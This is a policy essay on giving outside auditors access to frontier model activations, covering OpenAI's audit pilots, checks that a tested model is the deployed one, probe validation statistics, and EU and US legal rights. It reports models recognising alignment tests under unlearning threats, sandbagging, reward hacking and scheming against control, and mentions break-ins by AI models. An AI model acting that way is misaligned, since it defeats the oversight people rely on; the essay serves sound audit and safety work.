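None of these access lists includes the word "activations". Goodfire's comes closest. OpenAI says that Goodfire's interpretability researchers will "analyze model internals", which seems to require reading activations. But the published description doesn't specify which layers they can analyze, whether they may steer the model, or what they can take away.

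Goodfire is also the assessor whose role least resembles an auditor's. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience and expects them to use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, and Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but the public should read its results as the work of a specialist helping the developer rather than as an independent assessment of the models.

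METR has more freedom to choose its own questions. It sets the priorities and designs its own experiments within the agreed run and resources. Its access includes "sampling relevant checkpoints", which normally means sending them prompts and collecting the replies. This would let METR measure how often the model writes about being tested at each stage of the run, but not how often it recognises a test without writing so.

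Apollo Research's terms are less clear about access to activations. OpenAI promised it "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", along with selected checkpoints. Apollo Research has argued publicly that evaluators need activations, so it could reasonably expect those tools to include a way to read them, but OpenAI could just as reasonably say it never agreed to provide one.

Transluce can use some of its own tools on the models available to it and can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant these requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so the public would find out if OpenAI refused a request for activations. Every auditor should try to get this term, because it makes it harder for the developer to refuse access without a good reason and doesn't weaken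 the developer's security.

### Control over the findings

Activation tests depend on facts about the model's training that an auditor may learn only by talking to staff. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions over lunch that the company used its lie probe as a training signal. A clean result from that probe would then be weak evidence that the model doesn't lie. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research could not publish this information unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo Research established it independently, for example from training records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo Research could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

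This rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or talking about something outside the assessment. It also means auditors should ask for the training records at the start.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact any non-public information. Nearly everything about a closed model's activations is non-public, so for an activation test OpenAI could ask it to redact the layer, the probe, the scores and the examples. Transluce can disclose that redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. This usefully warns readers but doesn't let them check the evidence.

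The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. These are often a company's most capable models, and Apollo Research and Charnock and colleagues consider their internal use a major source of risk. If Transluce found a problem in one of them, only OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, would receive the details. The committee will get the complete, unredacted findings and may be able to act on a warning faster than the public could, but outsiders would have no way to know whether it had acted.

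### The dispute over scope

Critics quickly compared the pilots with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of the promise. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

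OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

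In early December, Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, one of the assessors, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access that OpenAI had intended to give. Chen said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision during talks. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was too limited to assess the claims Apollo Research had set out to examine. Apollo Research had said earlier that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

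OpenAI's announcement promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first stage of the work. Most readers would have expected much more than one part of one model's training. But "selected" left the choice to OpenAI, and Chen described only the initial access, which may still widen. Both sides could therefore be describing the same offer accurately.

With checkpoints from one part of training, an auditor can see whether a probe's score rises or falls during that part. The auditor also needs earlier checkpoints to find out where the tendency the probe measures came from, and records of the model at work inside the company to find out whether that tendency matters in practice. An agreement should therefore list the checkpoints and records by name before the auditors arrive.

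### Money and other ties

Transluce's staff take no payment from OpenAI. Apollo Research generally asks for fair market pay from the organisations it works for. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and takes staff with a financial interest off the evaluation. An unpaid auditor has to find other funders, which limits how long it can keep people on site. A paid auditor has a reason to want the next contract, even if no single payment depends on a result.

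The clearest conflict of interest concerns Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But its owners now know that OpenAI may be a buyer, and a harsh public report could lose them a later offer. An agreement could address this by requiring both companies to disclose any talks and by barring a purchase for a fixed period after the assessment. OpenAI's protocols include a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

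Apollo Research's tie to OpenAI is less obvious. The two have jointly tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming, so in the pilot Apollo Research may have to judge models trained with methods it helped to examine. This experience should also help its staff spot problems faster. Their joint work has produced uncomfortable results before, including evidence that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly prioritise satisfying the grader over following users' instructions.

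OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees who come on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Similarly, countries must consent to the individual nuclear inspectors who visit them. But a developer could use this power to keep out a persistent critic, so the agreement should require the developer to give a reason for each rejection.

### How the pilots compare with GovAI's proposal

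Charnock and colleagues propose a parity rule under which evaluators could read activations wherever comparable employees can, and the developer would have to justify any refusal. OpenAI's terms with Transluce reverse this default, because Transluce starts with a list and OpenAI decides whether to approve each addition to it.

The proposal also calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Fixed-length visits are cheaper and easier to arrange, but they are poorly suited to activation tests because auditors need to recheck a probe on each new checkpoint, and a company may change its model again the week after they leave. Six weeks should be enough to apply a probe that the auditor has already built and tested on an open model, but it is a short time to develop a new method. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in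 early 2027.

The proposal would give the developer a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redactions were material to their conclusions. Apollo Research's terms come close to this, while Transluce's allow OpenAI to request more. Transluce's terms are strong on escalation because they let Transluce take a disagreement from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. Charnock and colleagues would also require the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt and to report on its progress. In the longer run, they want serious unresolved concerns to reach a government body.

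To ease developers' worries about their reputations, the paper suggests exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. This would undermine the paper's other options, because a developer would be most tempted to withdraw when the findings were bad. An auditor that has to accept such a clause should at least keep the right to announce that the developer withdrew.

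### Apollo Research's four claims

Apollo Research starts from the developer's safety claims and asks evaluators to verify or disprove them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently if it is to continue safely. All of them concern subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors. OpenAI adopted nearly the same four for the pilot. Activations could contribute something to each:

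| Claim | Main evidence | What activations could add |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data and records of what earned rewards | Whether signs of deception grow stronger from one checkpoint to the next |
| Strong tests do not bring it out | Replies and reasoning under test | Whether the model silently recognises the tests, and what it does when steering suppresses that recognition |
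| Models have never attempted it in internal use | Records of the company's AI agents | A cheap way to screen far more transcripts |
| Reasoning about subversion would be detectable | Chain of thought | Whether the model represents plans that its written reasoning omits |

The third claim is the hardest to support, because "never" covers every session. Suppose auditors check n randomly chosen sessions with a perfect detector and find no subversion. If the true rate were p, the chance of that result would be

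(1 − p)ⁿ

If auditors find no attempts in n sessions, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean sessions, that limit is about 0.1%, which would still allow up to 1,000 attempts in a million sessions. A probe could screen all million, but if it raised a false alarm in 1% of them, someone would have to review about 10,000 sessions. On-site auditors can do this more easily than remote ones because they can consult the company's records and staff about each flagged session.

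When a test starts from a claim, everyone knows its purpose beforehand, which makes it easier to say which activations it needs. But auditors may overlook a danger that no claim covers. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to search more widely for "unknown unknowns", which requires broader access and more trust. An auditor could combine the two approaches by listing in the agreement the activations needed for each claim and reserving part of the visit, perhaps one day a week, to investigate anything that looks strange.

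## Checking that the model is the right one and the result is sound

Activation readings count as evidence only if the auditor shows that they came from the model the public uses and that the detector works. Even then, most of a good detector's alarms can be false, and a clean result can be consistent with a fair amount of misbehaviour.

### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

A model's name refers to a combination of weights, numerical precision, system prompt, safety filters and serving software, and the developer can change any of these without changing the name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, then reversed it within four days. Because the name stayed the same, researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

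Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe this case and test a possible remedy, a code that OpenAI attached to replies to identify the configuration behind them. Over two months, they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names. The most consistent name, a dated version that was supposed to be fixed, returned 37 different codes, and the least consistent returned 223. Hardware and software also affect the code, so a new one doesn't necessarily mean new weights. But auditors can't use such codes to show that the deployed system is the one they tested.

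The simplest alternative is a written assurance from the developer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results were not misleading. The assurance should name the checkpoint, precision, system prompt and filters, and commit the developer to reporting any changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) advises organisations to record which version answered each request, and to treat a changed identifier or a retirement notice as a reason for a new audit. Written answers can cover facts that no outside test would reveal, but they don't help if the developer is lying or mistaken.

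A developer can make its promise harder to break by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that a commitment reveals nothing about the model, yet the developer cannot later produce different weights that match it. The commitment should cover the exact file that the service loads. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) shows that converting the same weights to lower precision in different computing environments can give slightly different files. For one 4-bit format, a checker that tolerates these differences can miss tampering with up to 0.02% to 0.2% of the weights. A commitment alone doesn't prove that the public service runs the committed file. Proving that would take attestation from an enclave or one of the checks below.

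### Comparing outputs with the public service

An auditor can also ask the audited copy and the public service the same questions and compare the answers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used requests such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, because models differ in which answers they give most often. Testing 165 models with ten such tasks in four languages cost about $34. With the threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, the check rejected 7.3% of genuine matches and accepted 7.3% of mismatches.

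Those mismatches were between different models, and it would be harder to tell an audited checkpoint from a slightly retrained successor. Bruckner also had to exclude models with hidden reasoning that customers cannot switch off, including OpenAI's o-series and some flagship chat models.

Legitimate settings can also change a model's behaviour more than a change of weights does. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried six existing methods on services running the genuine open model Qwen3.5-27B. Three of the methods rejected it every time its reasoning mode was off.

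Lu and colleagues' method first runs the claimed model in every configuration the provider is allowed to use. It rejects a service only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. When they compared honest Qwen services with the default configuration alone, they wrongly rejected 68.6% of the services. Comparing with all nine permitted configurations cut this to 1.4%. Across eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average AUROC for detecting substituted models was above 0.99.

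To use this method, an auditor needs a list of permitted configurations from the developer and must be able to run the audited copy in each. The queries to the public service should come from ordinary accounts and look like ordinary use. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a developer who recognises the test prompts could tune a changed system to answer them as the old one did.

### Activation fingerprints

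A fingerprint made from activations can detect differences that rarely show up in text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method in which the service records the 128 largest numbers in the last hidden layer's activation once every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. A verifier later runs the whole transcript through a trusted copy of the model and compares the results. The method uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least.

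The main test counts how many of the 128 numbers differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size, and rejects the reply if more than 38 do. Honest runs on different processors and software differed in at most 28 exponents. Adding even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67. Ong and colleagues had no false alarms or misses when they tested changes of model, prompt and precision. They caution that 8-bit and 16-bit versions are hard to tell apart, and that light fine-tuning and small prompt edits are even harder to detect. Those are also the changes a developer is most likely to make between an audit and a release.

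*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more sensitive fingerprint, made by projecting each activation onto a few random directions. It distinguished a 4-bit model from the 16-bit original with an AUROC above 0.999 from two tokens. In the hardest comparison, an 8-bit cache on a 30-billion-parameter model running on different processors, it needed 7.25 bytes per token for near-perfect detection, while TOPLOC needed 32. The experiments changed precision and sampling settings, so they don't show how well the method would detect a slightly retrained checkpoint.

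Both fingerprints show only that the text and the activations are consistent with each other. A developer could have another model write the reply, run it through the audited model, and send a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the financial reason to cheat, since the provider still has to run the expensive model. But a developer trying to hide misbehaviour may not care about the cost. Their second method detects this substitution by fixing the random seed used to choose tokens. Over 98% of tokens then match when the verifier repeats the calculation, so text from another model stands out.

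All these methods require someone to rerun the model. If the model is closed, the rerun has to be done by a neutral host, inside an enclave or by the developer. If the developer does it, the comparison can reveal accidental mismatches but not deliberate fraud.

### Whether the activations are genuine

A developer could also send activations it had altered or made up. The auditor can run two checks that need only read access and little compute. Sending the same transcript on different days should give the same activations, apart from rounding differences. Two transcripts that share their first 200 tokens should also have matching activations for those tokens. These checks will catch many software faults and careless substitutions, but a determined developer could pass both.

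For stronger proof, the activations have to be tied to the weights. In the protocol that Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose, the developer first commits to every number computed during a run. The verifier picks one output number at random and checks that it follows from its inputs and the committed weights:

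aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the number being checked, the aᵢ are its inputs, the wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a fixed function. The verifier then picks one of the inputs and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the prompt. Checking isolated numbers worked badly because the differences between models mostly appeared in late layers.

Producing the proof took milliseconds in tests on Llama 2 7B and an image classifier, whereas full cryptographic proofs take minutes. Anchuri and colleagues failed in all their attempts to forge a proof, but they only conjecture that other attempts would fail too. The protocol also reveals some of the model. With one check per layer, a path through the illustrative 100-layer model would expose its depth, its width and about 1.6 million of its weights.

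Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this leak. *NanoZK* (2026) describes proofs for each layer that an auditor can check without knowing the weights. Such proofs have been very slow to produce. Ong and colleagues cite an earlier system that took 986 seconds to prove a single step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days.

In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor queries the public service as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof only after receiving the reply, so the developer can't give the auditor special treatment. This requires the server to log about 1 kB per token.

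| Check | What it can establish | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written assurance | Any fact the developer knows | The developer's cooperation | Depends on honesty and accuracy |
| Output comparison | Whether the service behaves like the audited model | Queries to both; a list of permitted configurations | Small changes of weights may not show |
| Activation fingerprint | Whether text and activations fit the claimed model | Fingerprints from the service; a trusted copy to rerun | Light fine-tuning is hard to detect |
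| Proof against committed weights | Whether activations follow from those weights | A commitment and new software on the server | Slow, or reveals parts of the model |

For most audits, a sensible minimum is a written assurance, a commitment to the deployed file, and an output comparison on release day. Fingerprints are worth adding if a neutral host can rerun the model.

### Testing the detector before trusting it

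*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) argues that AI safety evaluations are experiments and need to be interpreted as carefully as any other. For a probe, that means testing it on cases that could prove the auditor wrong.

A positive control is a case known to contain the behaviour the auditor is looking for. The developer could fine-tune four copies of the model to conceal a bad habit, and four more on the same amount of harmless text. Someone outside the audit team shuffles the eight copies and keeps the record of which is which. The auditor examines them all through the interface planned for the real audit and records a verdict on each before learning the answers. Even an auditor who knows that four are bad has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting all eight correctly by guessing.

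The four harmless copies are negative controls. Fine-tuning itself alters activations, so an auditor who compared the bad copies only with the original model might build a probe that detects fine-tuning instead of bad behavior. Some of the harmless copies should have odd but innocent habits, since double negatives were enough to set off the probes in the UK institute's sandbagging game. The auditor also needs ordinary transcripts on the same subjects as the suspicious ones. To use these controls, the auditor must be able to query the fine-tuned copies and read their activations. Ideally, the auditor would also have a say in the copies' training data, because a developer could otherwise supply examples that are easy to detect.

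Some of the bad copies should show a kind of behaviour missing from the probe's training data. Lie probes transfer poorly to unfamiliar lies, and a single average score would hide that weakness. Auditors need more labelled examples for this test, but no deeper access to the model.

To check what a probe is responding to, the auditor can change the prompt so that the property should appear or disappear and see whether the score changes with it. This requires read access and control over the system prompt. Apollo Research made a similar comparison using GPT-5.5's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that when prompts suggested high scores might lead to unlearning or block deployment, the model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of samples. None of the matched samples without that threat showed such signs, which links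 the model's suspicion to the threat.

With write access, the auditor can also steer the model along the direction the probe reads, using random directions of the same size as a control. If only the probe's direction changes its behaviour, the probe has probably found something the model uses. The probe could still be accurate even if nothing changes.

Training can also change what a probe detects, so auditors need reliable training records, which *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes to make hard to forge.

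### How many alarms are real

Suppose the controls show that a probe catches 90% of bad transcripts and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. If 0.5% of the transcripts are bad, then 10,000 transcripts contain 50 bad ones, and the probe catches 45. It also flags about 100 of the 9,950 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are right is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)) = 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.00995) ≈ 31%

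where s is the share of bad transcripts the probe catches, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of transcripts that are bad. If only 0.05% were bad, about 4% of the alarms would be right. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would do far more good than catching the last few bad transcripts. With 0.5% bad, it would raise the share of correct alarms to 82%.

An auditor therefore shouldn't report the share of flagged transcripts as the rate of misbehaviour. In this example the probe flags 1.445% of transcripts, nearly three times the true rate. If q is the share flagged, the auditor can correct for the errors:

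p = (q − f) / (s − f) = (0.01445 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.5%

The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 1.4%, the same number of alarms would imply that only 0.05% of transcripts were bad. A small control set can't measure the rate precisely enough to rule this out. If an auditor sees 3 false alarms in 300 harmless transcripts, the rate probably lies between about 0.2% and 2.9%. When bad behaviour is rare, the auditor should collect several thousand harmless transcripts and have people read the flagged ones.

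### What a clean result rules out

The earlier limit of about 0.1% after 3,000 clean sessions assumed a perfect detector. An imperfect one finds a bad transcript with probability sp instead of p, so the 95% limit comes from

(1 − sp)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / (sn)

where n is the number of transcripts.

| Share of bad transcripts the detector catches | Highest rate consistent with no confirmed cases in 3,000 |
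|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.20% |
| 20% | 0.50% |
| 0% | No limit |

The loss is small if the detector catches 90% of the behaviour being tested, but the auditor has to know that it does. If it caught 18 of 20 positive controls, its true detection rate could be as low as 68%, which would raise the limit to about 0.15%. For an unfamiliar kind of lie, the detection rate might be close to zero.

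The probe with a 1% false-alarm rate should also have flagged about 30 of 3,000 harmless transcripts. If it flagged none, the most likely explanation is a software fault or a badly set threshold. "No cases" should therefore mean that people read the flagged transcripts and confirmed none of them. Readers can miss bad transcripts too. If they recognise 80% of the bad transcripts that the probe flags, the two steps together catch 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and the limit is about 0.14%.

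The formula also assumes that the transcripts are independent. Three thousand transcripts made from 300 scenarios, ten from each, may provide little more evidence than 300 independent transcripts would. If all 300 were clean, they would rule out only rates above about 1%.

### What the report has to disclose

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) was published after leading companies had committed to letting outside evaluators in, and is about how to make the results useful. Readers of an audit report need enough detail to judge the result without relying on the auditor's reputation. Goyal and colleagues point to one format, the "audit cards" that Staufer and colleagues proposed for standardising evaluations. The cards include the level and type of access.

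OpenAI recommends that reports give the claim under test, the exact system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's best performance and the checks on validity. It does not try to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. An activation test needs some further entries:

| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Claim | The behaviour, the situations covered and what result would have counted against the claim |
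| Identity | Checkpoint, precision, system prompt and filters; how the auditor confirmed them; whether the public version matched |
| Access | Read or write; layers and tokens; raw activations or scores; what the auditor asked for and did not get |
| Detector | Who built it, its training examples, the threshold and when the auditor fixed it |
| Controls | Catches and false alarms as counts, separately for each kind of behaviour; whether the auditor was blind |
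| Result | Transcripts tested and how the auditor chose them; alarms, confirmed cases and the range of rates they allow |
| Independence | Payment, the developer's role in the test, and redactions |

Reports should give more than an AUROC, because readers can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect at the auditor's threshold. They should also give results from before and after people reviewed individual cases. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR excluded successes that came from reward hacking.

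Even careful reports can leave out basic facts. After METR published its GPT-5 evaluation, Lucas Sato of METR agreed on a forum that it would have been good to specify the variant, which was gpt-5-thinking. Sato also said that METR had redacted details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and that no redaction had affected its conclusions, though readers could not check this themselves.

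Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop if they rest on opaque judgement. A developer may have good reasons to keep the layer number, the probe and some transcripts secret. The auditor can still publish the counts and a cryptographic commitment to the withheld files, and give a second auditor all the files so that they can recalculate the result.

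## Legal rights to access and the terms of the agreement

An activation test needs either the developer's consent or a legal power that overrides a refusal. As of December 2026, the European Commission has the clearest such power, and it can appoint outside experts to use it. Other auditors depend on a contract with the developer, though an EU code of practice gives them some arguments for negotiating one.

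### The European Commission's power to demand access

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model for two reasons. It can check whether the developer is complying with the Act if the information it demanded under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but it is unclear from this wording alone whether that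 includes activations.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) removes most of the doubt. The regulation is binding, has been in force since 10 August, and says access may include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" during use. Reading activations is a way of inspecting a running model's state, and steering is a way of modifying it, although the regulation does not use the word "activations". The Commission can also ask for everything the developer's own employees can use. A developer could still object that a request goes too far, because the access has to suit the objectives of the evaluation, so it would help for the Commission to explain why the model's outputs could not answer its question.

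The Commission must specify the technical means and the deadline. It may also set minimum speeds, which is useful because capturing activations slows a model down, and require the developer to switch off logging that would record the tests. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates.

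Outside auditors can use these powers only if the Commission appoints them, for example from the scientific panel or through an open call. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, though such a contract does not automatically disqualify them. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which have some of the most relevant experience, all have current arrangements with OpenAI. If the Commission applies the independence test strictly, it may have to rely on experts who have studied only open models.

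### What the Commission has enforced so far

The Commission's visible enforcement has consisted of requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

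Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), links these requests to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. If their formal answers are also insufficient, the office will have its first ground for an evaluation under Article 92. However, Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

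No Commission test of activations appears to be public. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) shows that the EU can get access to a closed model, but such access may mean only an ordinary interface. Staffing is also a limit, because the evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100.

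Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to support full enforcement.

### The Code of Practice and the words "as appropriate"

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most relevant text for audits that the Commission does not run. Developers sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. They can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers that do not follow the Code must demonstrate compliance another way, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined.

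Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent external evaluators, whom signatories must normally involve. A signatory may go without them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe. It may also go without them if it starts looking early and still cannot find qualified evaluators, for example after a public call of 20 business days.

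The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. A developer could use that reading to argue that black-box access is enough, since best practice is one of the permitted standards. Best practice is also defined by what developers already accept, so access to activations doesn't qualify if no developer gives it to outsiders, which makes it hard for auditors to ask for it.

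Appendix 3.2 gives auditors a better argument, because it requires at least state-of-the-art techniques for minimising the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms. If neither the replies nor the chain of thought can reveal this, an auditor can argue that activations are necessary. But Appendix 3.2 also lists fine-tuning, which exposed hidden ability better than probes did in the UK institute's sandbagging game. The argument for activations is therefore stronger for testing whether a model silently recognises tests than for testing whether it hides an ability.

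Developers can also cite security risks, which the Code tells them to consider when they grant deeper access. But the same sentence of the Code requires them to put suitable security measures in place for the evaluation. That requirement supports returning scores instead of raw activations, or using an enclave, more than it supports refusing access.

The developer first decides what access is appropriate. Before release, signatories to the Code must then describe to the AI Office the access they gave to internal teams and external evaluators (Measure 7.3, in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Future of Life Institute's online edition). This lets the office see whether internal staff used activations and outsiders did not. The Code does not require equal access, but a large unexplained difference would be an obvious subject for a formal question.

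Outsiders are entitled to less access after a model's release than before it. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give selected evaluators free access to the most capable public version, a version with the fewest safeguards, and the chain of thought where available, but it does not require access to activations. Auditors who want activations should negotiate before release, under an agreement that continues afterwards.

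### American laws and proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require an audit or mention activations, so a developer can comply by giving outsiders only a chat interface and disclosing that it did so.

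New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that bring it close to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027. It too relies on published frameworks and incident reports and does not give auditors a right to examine a model's internals.

Illinois SB 315 goes further by providing for an annual independent audit, but a duty to undergo an audit doesn't determine how much access to the model the auditor gets. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own safety framework by reading documents and interviewing staff, without running the model. Anyone commissioning an audit under such a rule should name the activation tests in the contract instead of assuming that "audit" includes them.

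The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was introduced in Congress in July 2026, but it creates no rights unless it becomes law. The White House accord that OpenAI cites is not a statute either, so an auditor should not treat it as a substitute for a written right of access.

### Three frameworks for drafting the contract

Where the law leaves the depth of access open, auditors can refer to published standards. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock et al.). How useful this condition is for activation tests depends on how the contract describes the characteristic. Almost any access could count as sufficient if the description is "safety", but a chat interface is clearly insufficient if it is "whether the model recognises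 tests without mentioning them".

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) as a baseline for all frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not define the levels by activation tests, so the last column below is an interpretation.

| Level | General standard | What an activation test would probably need |
|---|---|---|
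| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with considerable reliance on the company's information | Scores computed by the developer, and a written assurance about the checkpoint |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | The auditor's own probe, blind controls and access to training records |
| AAL-3 | Greater confidence than AAL-2; not yet feasible | An independent rerun of the model on the saved transcripts |
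| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception; not yet feasible | Proof that the activations are genuine and come from the deployed weights |

A contract should state the intended level of assurance, because an auditor who receives only the developer's scores cannot promise to detect whether the developer has falsified them.

The framework by Hurel and colleagues, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, helps with the security terms. It lists seven risks and divides the safeguards into technical, procedural and contractual ones. It also assigns responsibility for each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. Applied to activation tests, its seven risks suggest the following terms:

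| Risk | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Limits on layers, tokens and total data; no combining of data from separate audits |
| Reconstruction of capabilities | No training on the activations except for the probes or autoencoders that the contract names |
| Manipulation of the model | Steering only on a separate copy, which the developer deletes afterwards |
| Bypassing of safeguards | Named users for any version with reduced safeguards |
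| Accidental exposure | Encrypted storage, and notice of any suspected leak within 24 hours |
| Stolen credentials | Hardware security keys and approved devices |
| Access that outlasts the audit | Accounts that expire automatically on a fixed date |

Hurel and colleagues base their safeguards on principles such as least privilege, which means giving people only the access their task requires. Developers will reasonably want this. But activation tests often involve some exploration, so an auditor who accepts a very narrow scope needs a quick way to change it.

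### Scope and changes

The contract should include the technical access request as an annex, so that the terms covering layers, tokens, checkpoint and form of results are as legally binding as the price. It should also allow some changes without a new agreement. For example, it could let the auditor move the probe to any of three other layers, or process 20% more tokens, as long as the form of the results stays the same.

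For larger changes, the developer could have two business days to agree or refuse in writing. If it doesn't answer, the contract should treat this as a refusal that the auditor may report. Treating silence as consent would favour the auditor more, but few security teams would accept it.

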